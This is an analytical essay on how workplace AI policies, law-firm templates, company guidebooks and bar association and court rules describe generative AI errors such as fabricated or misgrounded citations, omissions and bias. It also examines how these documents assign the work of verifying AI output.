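# How workplace AI policies written by firms and professional bodies describe model failure

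## What workplace AI policies are and how to read one for its assumptions about error

A workplace AI policy is a set of written rules on how people may use artificial intelligence tools in their jobs. Most of these policies appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code in response to a request. Employers write them for their staff, and professional bodies write them for lawyers, doctors, engineers and surveyors. Bloomberg Law's *Sure, You’ve Got an AI Policy, But Is Everyone Following It?* (2024) reports that most policies require people to get consent before uploading data, tell clients when AI has played a part, and have humans vet output before trusting it.

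That last rule rests on the assumptions that the technology makes mistakes, that a person who looks will find them, and that the person will have time to look. Assumptions like these make up a policy's error model, which covers what form an AI tool's failures take, how often they happen, how visible they are, and who can catch them. Policies seldom set out their error model in one place, so a reader has to infer it from the wording. How much weight the wording carries depends on who wrote the document and what happens to someone who ignores it.

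### The kinds of document

An internal policy is an employer's instruction to its employees. Legal, personnel or IT staff usually draft it, and an employee who breaks it faces discipline. Littler, an employment law firm, says the basic purpose is to set clear guidelines that produce "consistently compliant behavior by all employees".

Many employers start from a template published by a law firm or a vendor of personnel documents. A template binds nobody until an employer adopts it. Once an employer adopts *Acceptable Use of Generative AI Tools*, a sample policy from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, an employee who breaches it can be fired immediately and face legal action. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy*, by O'Keefe, Young and Morris, also covers contractors and outside vendors.

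Templates can also pass on drafting mistakes. The scope clause of Zywave's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2026) excludes any tool that the employer has formally approved, and a later clause forbids employees to use tools that lack this approval. Taken literally, the policy requires employees to review output for accuracy only when it comes from tools they are forbidden to use. Fisher Phillips' sample has the same exclusion, so an employer who adopts it needs a separate rule for errors from approved tools.

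Companies also publish statements about AI for customers, investors and regulators. *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) analysed documents from 160 companies, and many of them are statements of this kind, such as HSBC's principles for the ethical use of data and AI. These statements are public commitments, but they rarely include instructions for what an employee should do with a particular draft. A company that ignores its own principles mostly risks its reputation.

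Advice is the least binding form of policy in the professions. A bar association's ethics committee may issue an opinion on how existing conduct rules apply to a new technology. Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* contrasts these advisory opinions with rules that carry disciplinary authority. The bar can discipline a lawyer for breaking the underlying rule, but not for disagreeing with the opinion. Professional guidance has a similar status and is usually broader, covering confidentiality, fees and supervision as well as accuracy.

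California's advice to lawyers on generative AI could become binding only a few years after it was first issued. The State Bar published practical guidance in November 2023, which LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes as a "living document" with no binding authority. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since replaced it. Meanwhile, the state's Supreme Court had told the bar to consider moving the guidance into its formal rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which were open for a second round of public comment until August 6, 2026, include a duty to verify the "accuracy and existence" of authorities before citing them to a court.

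The legislature also passed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it as a law that stops lawyers from fully handing core legal work to AI. California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) quotes its central duty, to take "reasonable steps" to verify what the tool produces. As a statute, it binds every attorney in the state, regardless of their firm's written policy, if it has one.

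Professional standards can also be binding. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) applies its AI standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), to members and regulated firms worldwide. The standard took effect on March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026). It uses "must" only for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, where a surveyor may choose an alternative that works as well or better. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary proceedings and expects judges to do the same in court. Few company templates define their verbs this way, so it is hard to tell which of their instructions are mandatory.

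### How a language model produces text, and how the text goes wrong

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole passage of tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore a product:

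P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and further training shifts them towards answers that people or automatic graders rate well.

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a case on late delivery of goods. The model assigns high probabilities to tokens that form a plausible case name. If its training text discussed a famous case on the point, the name will often be real. If not, the model can still produce two parties, a court and a year in the correct format, because it does not check the name against a register of decided cases. Many workplace products add a search for this reason. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document collection and gives the model what it finds, and the model answers from that. The documents are then real, but the model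 still generates its sentences about them token by token, so those sentences can be wrong.

Pullinger and Rowlands define a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail at its function. Policies for office work tend to use one word, "hallucination", for several failure modes. It is useful to distinguish them because a check that finds one will miss another.

Fabrication is output that refers to something that does not exist. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, a global firm, submitted a court filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations. An existence check, which confirms that a cited source is real, exposes an invented case within minutes.

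A working link does not rule out misgrounding, where the tool cites a real source for something the source does not say. For example, a personnel assistant might tell an employee that she may carry over ten days of leave and link to the company's leave policy, which allows five. She can find the mistake only through a support check, which means opening the document and reading the clause.

An omission may leave no citation to check. For example, an AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. If the patient mentions that she has stopped taking her blood thinner and the draft leaves this out, every sentence in the note can still be true. To find the omission, the doctor has to compare the note with the consultation, from memory or from a recording.

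Outdated information was once correct, so a bookkeeper who asks for a tax threshold and gets last year's figure may find an official page that confirms it.

Bias is a systematic tilt for or against some group. A manager might use a tool to summarise a team's performance notes, and the summaries might emphasise potential for the younger staff and reliability for the older. No single summary would look wrong, so the manager would have to think of comparing them to notice the pattern.

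A model can give different answers to the same input because it chooses tokens partly at random. An insurance clerk who submits the same water-damage claim twice may read first that the policy covers it and then that the policy excludes it. If the clerk submits the claim only once, they see one confident answer and no sign that another run might contradict it.

### Five questions for any policy

These distinctions lead to five questions that bring out the error model of a document, whether it is a one-page template or a statute.

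1. What goes wrong? Which of the failures above does the document name, and which does its wording leave out?
2. How often does it go wrong? Is there a rate, a comparison between tools or tasks, or only a "may"?
3. Can the user see the error in the output itself?
4. Who is to catch it, and by what check?
5. Does the document take the effort of checking into account?

Most company templates have some version of the instruction "always verify AI output before relying on it." In Fisher Phillips' sample, responses "must always be carefully verified by a human". Zywave makes employees responsible for reviewing content for accuracy before use, and O'Keefe and colleagues tell users to "remain vigilant".

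The bare instruction to verify output doesn't specify what might be wrong with it. Checking the output can catch fabrication, because the error is in the text, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions, since a user can confirm every line of a summary without learning what it leaves out. Checking a single output also misses bias and inconsistency, which appear only across several outputs. The real templates go somewhat further. Fisher Phillips names false answers and outdated information, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn of "incomplete" output, which at least points towards omission.

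On frequency, "always" does the work that a number might have done. The duty is the same for a tool that errs in one answer out of five and for a tool that errs in one out of five thousand. This would be harmless if verification caught everything. Suppose a tool makes errors in 50 of 1,000 outputs. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds, and the residual error is what remains:

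residual error = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If checking catches 90% of 50 faulty outputs, 5 get through, and if it catches 50%, 25 do. The error rate stops mattering only when checking catches 100%, so a policy that treats an instruction to verify as sufficient in effect assumes that rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is one reason to expect a lower one.

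An instruction to "verify" can also rest on the assumption that errors are visible. Strictly, verifying output means checking it against something independent of the tool, such as the cited case, the patient or a separate calculation. But a hurried employee could fairly take the word to mean rereading the draft carefully, which catches only errors that look like errors. Instructions to be vigilant have the same weakness, because a misgrounded citation reads exactly like a sound one.

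The instruction implies that whoever typed the request must catch the error. It does not address whether that person knows the subject, although people often turn to a tool because they do not, and it does not specify how to check. By contrast, Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports the law firm Holland & Knight's reading of Senate Bill 574, under which reasonable verification may require a lawyer to confirm that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. Each of those is a separate task with its own source to consult, and a lawyer can tell afterwards whether it was done. For court filings, the bill also requires personal verification of every citation, which Holland & Knight notes includes citations from a paralegal or an old brief.

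The instruction to "always" check output ignores the effort that checking takes. Checking a draft may take longer than writing it would have, and a worker in that position can only stop using the tool or check less than the rule demands. The phrase "reasonable steps" in the California statute leaves room to argue about how much checking is enough. The surveyors' standard suggests a more definite approach, in which a firm has to state how human judgement will bear on its AI use. Pullinger and Rowlands mention dip-samples of outputs as one way to do this. A firm that samples has accepted that some output will go out unread, and can decide how much.

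The word "relying" also needs interpreting, because employees rely on some outputs more than others. An employee who reads a summary instead of the contract relies on it heavily, perhaps without noticing, but asking for ten possible titles for a talk involves no such reliance. The surveyors' standard uses material impact on the service as its test, and one of its examples is a document summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report.

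### What the wording cannot settle

Most internal policies stay private, which distorts any study of them. Where Jiao and colleagues found no official guideline, they used statements from the company's website or, failing those, press interviews with its head. Their entries for Apple and JPMorgan Chase carry the titles of news stories about those firms restricting ChatGPT. The entry for Penguin Random House is a report that its chief executive hopes AI will help sell more books. Jiao and colleagues also replaced companies that had made no statement, so the collection leans towards firms that speak publicly about AI. Templates are easier to obtain, but they show what lawyers and vendors recommend, and an employer may have deleted or greatly expanded the verification clause.

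A policy's text does not establish what people do. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) reports a SurveyMonkey poll from July 2026 in which 55% of US workers said their employer had no official AI policy. The poll measured awareness, so some of those workers probably have a policy they have never seen. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools.

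A policy's warnings can also be out of date. Fisher Phillips' sample policy still lists Google's Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, so its warnings about false answers may describe the tools of that period better than current ones.

The hardest part of reading a policy for its assumptions about error is telling why a clause is there. Rocket Lawyer's *Establish rules for employee use of AI at work*, a sales page for a template, says a policy can help reduce risks "to the company itself". Insurers have an interest as well. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette they were surprised by how many questions about AI appeared on the renewal form for the firm's professional indemnity insurance. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, includes one about validation and monitoring. *AI in the Practice*, by the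 insurance broker Gallagher, tells law firms that their policy should, at a minimum, require human verification of all AI work product before it goes out, and that insurers increasingly treat not having a policy as a risk factor. A firm that follows this advice will have a verification clause whether or not anyone there has thought about how the tools fail.

Zywave's template makes employees "responsible for the accuracy, legality and appropriateness" of work that uses AI content. That sentence would be equally useful to an employer at any error rate, because it assigns responsibility for mistakes. The absence of an error rate in a policy is therefore weak evidence that its writer thinks errors are rare. A clause that names a particular check or kind of error is better evidence of what the writer believes about the technology, since a clause that only assigns blame needs neither.

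## What company policies say about AI error

*IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of documents from 160 companies, 104,565 words in total, and a linked paper, *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, analyses it. Few of the documents are rules that an employee could follow or break, which makes the dataset less useful for finding clauses that name a particular check or kind of error. A handful of templates and guidebooks from elsewhere are a better guide to how companies think AI fails.

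### The 160-company collection

Jiao and colleagues chose prominent companies in 14 sectors, with 30 companies from information technology and ten from each of the other sectors, and aimed for a spread of countries. The documents average about 650 words. The dataset went online in June 2024, but some of the material is much older. One page from CSL, an Australian drug maker, dates from 2020, according to its web address, two years before ChatGPT was released.

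The list has 160 rows but fewer than 160 companies, because CSL, Infosys and the New York Times each appear twice. Many rows are not policies, which is clear from their titles alone. The entry for the luxury goods group LVMH is about joining a Stanford programme, and the one for the games studio Supercell is about a venture fund. The lock maker Dormakaba's entry is about a product that detects people slipping through a door behind someone else. For DPZ&T, a Brazilian advertising agency, the list gives a news item about Domino's Pizza, whose stock ticker is DPZ. Catching that error requires checking whether the source supports the entry, not just whether it exists.

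A few titles, such as that of Fujitsu's guidelines on using generative AI, sound like instructions to users. Elsevier's entry also contains firm rules, but they apply to researchers who submit papers to its journals.

The analysis works by counting words. A program splits each document into words, drops very common ones (stopwords) and cuts the rest down to a stem, so that "risks" counts as "risk". It then weights each word by how distinctive it is. In the textbook form of this measure, known as TF-IDF, the weight of a word t in a document d is

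weight(t, d) = (occurrences of t in d) × log(N / number of documents containing t)

where N is the total number of documents. A word that appears in every document scores zero, because log(1) is zero. The software that Jiao and colleagues used adds a constant to avoid zeros, but the principle is the same, and a warning that every company prints counts for less than one peculiar to a few. They also compared the vocabularies of whole sectors, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Information technology and consulting scored 0.69, while translation and construction scored 0.26.

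This method can show what companies write about, but it is much worse at showing what they require. The software's standard list of stopwords, which are removed before analysis, includes "not", "should" and "before", so "do not publish before human review" becomes "publish human review".

"Privacy" appears 227 times in the ten legal-sector documents. In the analysis, "misinformation" appears 19 times, "disclosure" 14 and "skepticism" 5. The gap may reflect more attention to privacy than to these other topics, though one of the ten legal documents is about data protection and privacy legislation and could account for a good share of the 227. The discussion doesn't include counts for "accuracy", "error" or "verify".

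Jiao and colleagues describe themes in what the documents say about human review, but they don't give counts. News organisations keep people involved to protect accuracy, translation companies present AI as an aid to translators, and legal firms stress oversight. None of this explains how a person would find a mistake. Jiao and colleagues also complain that many of the documents are marketing, in which companies call their tools "revolutionary" without offering evidence. A company selling an AI product has little reason to publish how often the product is wrong.

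### The wording on error and checking

Fisher Phillips offered a sample policy with its article *The 10 Things All Employers Must Include in Any Workplace AI Policy* in June 2023, during the first months of ChatGPT's use at work. In the policy, the firm describes many AI tools as "prone to 'hallucinations,' false answers or information, or information that is stale". Employees must verify that any response "that you intend to rely on or use is accurate, appropriate, not biased", respects other people's intellectual property and privacy, and complies with company policy and the law.

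This lists results but no method for reaching them. An employee can look up a date, but bias seldom shows in a single answer, and most employees have no way to tell whether a paragraph copies copyrighted text.

The template by O'Keefe and colleagues warns of "erroneous or nonsensical information or results that are not real" and tells staff never to rely on AI tools "for important inquiries". It also recommends the tools for "sorting, ranking, and evaluating large quantities of documents", a use in which errors are especially hard to see. If a tool sorts 5,000 emails and ranks the one that matters near the bottom, a reviewer who reads only the top of the list won't see the mistake.

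O'Keefe and colleagues include a duty to report errors, which most policies lack. Staff must immediately contact a named person when a tool produces erroneous, incomplete or misleading output. The company then investigates and may suspend the tool. If everyone complied, the employer could estimate an error rate from the reports. But workers have little reason to start an investigation over a small error they have already corrected, such as a wrong date.

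Panasonic Connect's *生成AI利活用ガイドブック* (2025), a guidebook on generative AI for all the company's staff in Japan, lists accuracy first among six risks. It attributes fabrication to unreliable training data and to the model's reliance on how often words occur, and it describes how an American lawyer was fined for using invented precedents. Staff must check any objective claims in a text by searching the web or using a system that checks answers.

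In the guidebook's worked example, an employee asks the in-house assistant who the president of Panasonic is and then runs a separate search. If the search gives a different answer, the employee has reason to doubt the assistant's. Staff may use AI to help with checking, but a person has to make the final judgement. The guidebook also suggests telling the model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing something, but warns that this helps only to a limited extent.

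Panasonic Connect's guidebook requires staff who use a retrieval-augmented generation tool to look at the source files listed with the answer. They must check the files for customer information that the company has no permission to use and for material that doesn't suit the purpose. The guidebook doesn't require them to check whether the files support the answer, although they would already have the files open.

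The Japanese city of Koriyama (2025) gives its employees five short rules. Two concern errors: staff should generally not use output as it stands, and they must discard output that contains false information. The latter rule works only if staff can recognise false information.

In January 2026, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues published a paper on the use of language models at the accounting and consulting firm EY, *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*. It mostly discusses how to build systems that make fewer mistakes. It lists eight types of hallucination, including inconsistent answers and misread policies, where the model ignores an exception. The category of invented citations includes references that "don't support the claim", so it covers misgrounding as well as fabrication. Omission is not one of the eight types, though ignoring an exception is an example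 of it.

Shoeibi and colleagues write that "human-in-the-loop verification does not scale to enterprise deployment". One of their proposals is software that breaks a draft into separate claims and searches trusted documents for evidence on each. A model then labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The system revises or withholds claims that have no source, and it can send low-scoring sentences to a human reviewer. Because a model checks whether the evidence supports each claim, the value of the check depends on how often that model is wrong.

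They also give example limits for errors: fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs for an audit tool, up to five for a tax tool and up to ten for a consulting tool. Showing that a tool meets one of these targets requires checking many outputs. If one output in 1,000 were faulty, reviewers who missed nothing would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding no faults in 3,000 outputs. The limits also depend on what counts as an output, since a one-line answer and a 20-page report could each count as one.

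| Document | Forms of error named | Error rate | Check required | Time or staff provided | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher Phillips sample policy | False answers, stale information, bias | None | A human verifies every response before use | None | Discipline, up to immediate dismissal |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Erroneous, unreal, incomplete, misleading or biased output | None | Careful review; report bad output | Training, if the employer requires it; a contact for reports | Discipline, up to dismissal |
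| Panasonic Connect | Plausible falsehoods, bias, faulty code | None | Fact-check objective claims; a person makes the final decision | No hours; a second reader for hard judgements about bias | None in the guidebook |
| Shoeibi and colleagues | Eight types, including inconsistency and misread policy | Example limits of 1, 5 and 10 unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs | Automated claim checks, then human review of flagged output | Example deadlines of 12 hours for escalation and 24 for correction | Not a staff rule |

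None of the three documents for staff sets aside working hours for checking, but an early checklist makes the employer partly responsible for it. Fordham's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2023) recommends systems that remind employees to verify output and a check of generated code for security holes by "appropriate personnel".

More recent advice from Fisher Phillips, from 2025, tells employers to train staff to spot "red flags" such as an overconfident tone, fake citations and missing links. The same article warns that AI presents fiction with "the tone and confidence of truth", so tone is a poor sign of error. The errors it describes also need different checks. One employer advertised an entry-level job that asked for five to seven years' experience, and nobody applied. Anyone who knew the job could have caught that mistake by reading the advertisement. Newspapers printed a summer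 reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, and catching that would have required looking up the titles.

### Data leaks and wrong answers

Critics often complain that company policies focus more on data leaks than on wrong output. This is true of the Fisher Phillips sample, which has about 150 words on what employees may enter into a tool and about 70 on errors in the output. In the template by O'Keefe and colleagues, the clauses on the two subjects are of similar length, but three of its drafting notes for employers accompany the confidentiality section and none accompany the paragraphs on errors.

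The complaint fits the other documents less well. Panasonic Connect gives three pages to accuracy and three to handling data, and Koriyama has two rules on faulty output and one on confidential information. Shoeibi and colleagues write almost entirely about errors. However, three of the seven points in Panasonic Connect's checklist for choosing a tool cover data security, and only one covers what the vendor discloses about the model's performance and limits. These documents are too few to establish a trend.

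Firms have good reasons to put leaks first. An employee can correct a wrong figure until somebody acts on it, but cannot recall a client's file after sending it to an outside company. Entering the file may also break a confidentiality agreement or a privacy law, even if no one reads it. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their template, ChatGPT's terms allowed OpenAI to use what people typed to improve its services. LexisNexis (2025) still advises employers to prohibit entering confidential information into any AI platform without express authorisation, and to require independent verification of output.

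A ban on entering data is also much easier to obey than an instruction to find errors, because employees usually know before they type whether a document contains a client's name. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* gives the example of a major consulting firm that forbids client information in prompts. Its analysts can follow that rule without knowing how models fail. In interviews for *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), some product managers described using ChatGPT with redacted information, while others kept to their employer's own chatbot. Employees have no similar way to remove errors from an answer before they read it.

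These reasons are weaker when an employer buys a tool under a contract that keeps its data private. The contract reduces the risk of a leak but not the risk of wrong answers, which can be the larger danger for a firm that sells advice. Consultancies have already published reports with invented sources.

### A 20-page report under blanket and graded rules

Suppose an analyst uses an AI tool to write a 20-page report on the market for industrial batteries, and the report contains 150 factual claims. Under a blanket rule such as the one in the Fisher Phillips sample, the analyst must verify all 150. At two minutes each, that takes five hours, not counting any work on bias or intellectual property. The rule applies equally to the year a company was founded and to a sales forecast that a client will base an investment on, so it doesn't help an analyst with only one hour choose which 30 claims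 to check.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that the analyst must first decide whether the report is an "important inquiry", in which case they may not rely on the tool. For any other report, the analyst must review the text carefully, get a supervisor's approval before distributing it, and disclose that AI generated the content.

Panasonic Connect's advice depends on who will see the result. For internal documents, it considers the risk limited, as long as staff protect confidential data and a person makes the final check. For documents that go outside the company, staff should treat the output as a rough draft, revise it before use and keep a record of how they used AI. If the battery report is for a client, the analyst should rework it as well as check its facts.

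The audience is an imperfect measure of risk, though. In one of the guidebook's own examples of harm, false information in an internal plan for a new product leads management to a bad decision. A battery report for the company's board would fall into the milder category even if the board were about to build a factory based on it.

Another option is to grade by task. JUAS's *生成AI活用ガイドライン* (2026), a template from a Japanese association of companies that use IT systems, is built around some 20 industry examples, each with its risks and recommended actions. The association wants the large majority of people who don't yet use generative AI to become everyday users, and cites a government survey that puts business use at 46.8% in Japan and 84.7% in the United States. Specific advice is more useful for that purpose than a general warning, though an analyst whose task isn't among the examples has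 to find the nearest match.

The system that Shoeibi and colleagues propose would change the analyst's job more than any of these. Software would check the claims first, and the analyst would see only the ones it flagged. If it flagged 15 of 150 claims, the analyst could check them in half an hour at the same pace. The firm would still have to sample the other 135 to see whether the software was right to pass them.

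Graded rules depend on definitions that people can apply. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers and their clients, found that many clients' policies prohibit AI on "sensitive topics" but rarely define them. Many policies also stress the limits of AI without giving workers guidance they could act on. The term "important inquiries" is similarly hard to apply. In 2025, Fisher Phillips advised employers to avoid AI-generated content for contracts, regulatory filings, public statements and policy documents. This advice is easier to apply because it names specific kinds of document, and most employees can tell whether they are writing a contract.

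A blanket rule avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the risk in advance. But if the rule requires five hours of checking and the analyst has only one, the analyst will still have to decide which claims to check based on their risk, and the employer won't know how the analyst chose.

An analyst could check every claim in the battery report and still not discover that it leaves out the largest manufacturer. To notice, the analyst would need a list of manufacturers from a source other than the tool. Of these documents, only the template by O'Keefe and colleagues tells staff to look for "incomplete" output, and it doesn't tell them what to compare the output with.

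## What bar associations and courts tell lawyers

Company templates rarely specify how much checking is enough. In July 2024, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of US lawyers, tried to answer that question for the profession in Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The ABA cannot discipline anyone, but states base their binding rules on its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and state bars sometimes copy its opinions.

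The committee's standard is an "appropriate degree" of independent verification or review, which depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who relies on AI output without that review may breach Model Rule 1.1, the duty to represent clients competently. The standard leaves a lot to the lawyer's judgement, and critics have objected to two passages in which the committee lets a lawyer check less.

### How Opinion 512 explains error

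According to the committee, generative AI tools may produce unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory results if their training data is limited, outdated or biased. It says the tools may also combine accurate information into a false result because they do not understand the meaning of their text. Some are prone to "hallucinations", which the committee describes as plausible answers with no basis in fact.

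This description covers more kinds of failure than most company templates do. "Incomplete" results include omissions, and a tool can produce misgrounding by combining accurate pieces into a false whole. For example, it might cite a real case about late delivery for a real rule on damages, although the court in that case never discussed damages. The word "plausible" implies that a lawyer can't count on spotting an invented case just by reading the draft.

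The committee is more specific about court filings. Before filing, a lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, misleading arguments and missing controlling authority (law the court has to follow, such as a higher court's decision). The lawyer has to search independently to find decisions that the tool missed.

Model Rule 3.3, an older rule, requires lawyers to tell the court about controlling authority that directly contradicts their client's position and that the other side has not mentioned, but only if they know of it. A lawyer who relied on a tool that missed such a decision may not know of it, so the duty of competence has to cover that situation.

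The causes the committee lists have different remedies. A legal publisher can reduce the problem of limited data by using retrieval-augmented generation with its database of court decisions, but this does much less to prevent false combinations. A lawyer who thinks errors come mainly from poor data would therefore expect such a tool to need much less checking, while one who worries about false combinations would still expect to read the cases.

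### The two passages that allow less review

In one passage, the committee considers a lawyer who uses a tool to review and summarise many long contracts. It writes that the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all of them if the lawyer has tested the tool by reading a smaller subset, comparing those contracts with the tool's summaries and finding the summaries accurate.

In the other passage, the committee says that lawyers may need to do less review when a tool is "designed specifically for the practice of law" or performs a discrete legal task "such as generating ideas". It adds that this applies particularly when the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

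The Mississippi Bar copied the second passage word for word into its Ethics Opinion 267, where it also tells lawyers to "trust but verify" AI output. *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026), published in the National Law Review, criticizes both opinions and argues that lawyers should instead treat output as unverified until they have confirmed it.

The article describes a lawyer who has used a tool built for legal research, thinks it works well and has never seen it invent a case. Under the second passage, this lawyer could decide to check less and end up filing fake citations. The article also points out that the committee itself calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target". If vendors keep changing their tools, experience from last week may not apply today.

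The committee's own evidence also gave it little reason to assume that a tool is more reliable because it was designed for legal practice. A footnote in the opinion cites a Stanford study, which found that leading legal research tools designed specifically for lawyers hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those were the figures available when the committee wrote the passage. They date from 2024, so the argument about changing tools applies to them too, and they can't establish how often current products fail.

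The best defence of the committee is that it attached conditions. It wrote that less review "may" be enough, and it tied the amount to the task, testing and experience. Generating ideas, for example, needs less checking. If a tool suggests 20 questions for a witness and six are useless, the lawyer can cross them out. The lawyer in the article's example would still violate the opinion by filing fake citations, because the committee separately requires a review of citations before anything goes to court.

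That defence works for court filings, but much of what lawyers write never reaches a court. Suppose a lawyer relies on a legal tool's description of a case to tell a client by email that a clause in an employment contract is unenforceable. The rule on filings doesn't apply, and no opposing lawyer will look up the case. The committee allows less checking when a tool is "designed specifically for the practice of law" or is used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, so a legal tool qualifies whatever the task. The permission to check less therefore matters most where nobody else is likely to find the error.

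Experience is also a poor guide to errors that a lawyer has never looked for. Suppose a lawyer has looked up all 300 cases that a tool cited over a year and found that every one exists. This is good evidence that the tool seldom invents cases, and it can justify checking less often whether cited cases exist. It doesn't justify checking the tool's descriptions of cases less often, because if the lawyer didn't read the cases, the tool could have misdescribed 30 of them and the lawyer would still remember it as reliable.

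The contract passage is more convincing because a lawyer who compares a summary with the full contract can find omissions as well as false statements. The National Law Review article objects that the committee does not address how much is at stake, what would happen if the tool missed a provision, or whether the tested subset is representative. If a lawyer tests the tool on 20 leases that all use the landlord's standard form, the result may not apply to 50 others with handwritten amendments.

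The tool could also change between the test and the review. The article lists several things that might change: the model, the prompt, the vendor's settings, and the software that reads and retrieves the documents. It would allow subset testing for a limited first pass, but would require a recent test of the same tool, workflow and set of documents for any further reliance on the summaries. The committee also doesn't specify a sample size, which determines how rare an error the test can detect, or explain whether a single mistake in the subset means the tool has failed.

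The article and the committee disagree less than the article's title suggests. The article proposes that lawyers verify output "according to risk", so it would also let the amount of checking vary. They differ on what justifies less checking. The article would allow less when little depends on the answer, while the committee would also allow less because of the kind of tool and the lawyer's history with it. The article's argument is better for research, where a lawyer's impression of a tool depends on which errors the lawyer looked for, but the committee's is better for large sets of documents, where refusing to accept any test would mean reading everything.

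### California's revised guidance

The State Bar of California took a stricter approach when it replaced its guidance in 2026. It writes that competence "requires more than the mere detection and elimination" of fabricated results. Before using a system for legal work, lawyers must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources and limitations. They must then apply their own professional judgement to all the output they use in legal services. The bar acknowledges that these duties depend on the client, the matter and the tool, among other factors, but it does not state that a legal product or a familiar one needs less review.

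The State Bar also says that lawyers must periodically reassess what an AI system can do and what its risks are, because updates change these systems over time. This includes reassessing a system when they start using it for a new kind of legal task. The State Bar doesn't say how often to reassess, and a lawyer may not even know that a vendor has replaced the model behind a product. A lawyer could comply by testing the tool every month on a set of research questions with known answers, although this would only reveal changes in the kinds of work the questions cover.

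The State Bar's guidance describes output that may be probabilistic and may be "false, misleading, fabricated, incomplete, or biased". It also warns that these systems encourage trust because they project confidence and resemble human writing. This is a warning about automation bias, so the guidance treats the reviewer, as well as the tool, as a source of error.

The State Bar gives using AI to screen clients or job candidates as an example of where bias can arise. It asks law firms to set up policies and mechanisms to identify bias. A firm is better placed to do this than an individual lawyer because it can compare many decisions.

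A duty to review all output is hard to apply to large jobs, however. Suppose a firm uses AI to sort 50,000 emails by relevance to a lawsuit. If each label counts as output, the firm must read all 50,000 emails to check them, and it has saved no time. The State Bar asks for review "consistent with the learning and skill reasonably necessary" for the work, which may leave room for sampling. But it gives no example of when a sample would be enough, while the ABA committee tried to give one.

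The ABA committee lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft for accuracy and completeness, and the State Bar also allows charges for reviewing and editing output. Under hourly billing, a lawyer therefore loses nothing by checking carefully. The State Bar also suggests flat fees as an alternative that could pass on to clients some of the time AI saves. But under a flat fee, every extra hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit, which gives the lawyer a reason to check less.

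A proposed comment to Rule 1.1 of California's rules of professional conduct, on competence, would also require lawyers to verify any AI output they use in representing a client. The comment needs the approval of the state's Supreme Court. In California, comments help lawyers interpret the rules but aren't in themselves a basis for discipline. The same package of proposed amendments would put the duty to verify authorities before citing them to a court in a rule itself.

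### New York's bar guidelines

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long. The association's House of Delegates approved the guidelines on October 31, 2026. They are advisory because the state's courts, not the association, discipline lawyers in New York.

Guideline 3A covers "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work", and a separate guideline, 8A, covers accuracy in court submissions. The guidelines therefore treat checking as part of ordinary legal work, including advice that never reaches a judge. Guideline 1B groups reliability and bias with "Consequential Uses", a term with its own glossary entry. This grouping suggests grading uses by what depends on the output, as the National Law Review article also recommends.

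Another guideline, 3B, covers AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations. A summary of a client meeting could easily omit something, and lawyers can't check it against a legal database. The association also recommends approving periodic updates to the guidelines, so it evidently expects parts of them to go out of date.

### What courts make lawyers certify

Courts have been more direct than the bar associations, which ask for an appropriate degree of review. Some courts list what a person must check before filing a document. The details of these lists matter because checking that a cited source supports a claim takes much longer than checking that the source exists.

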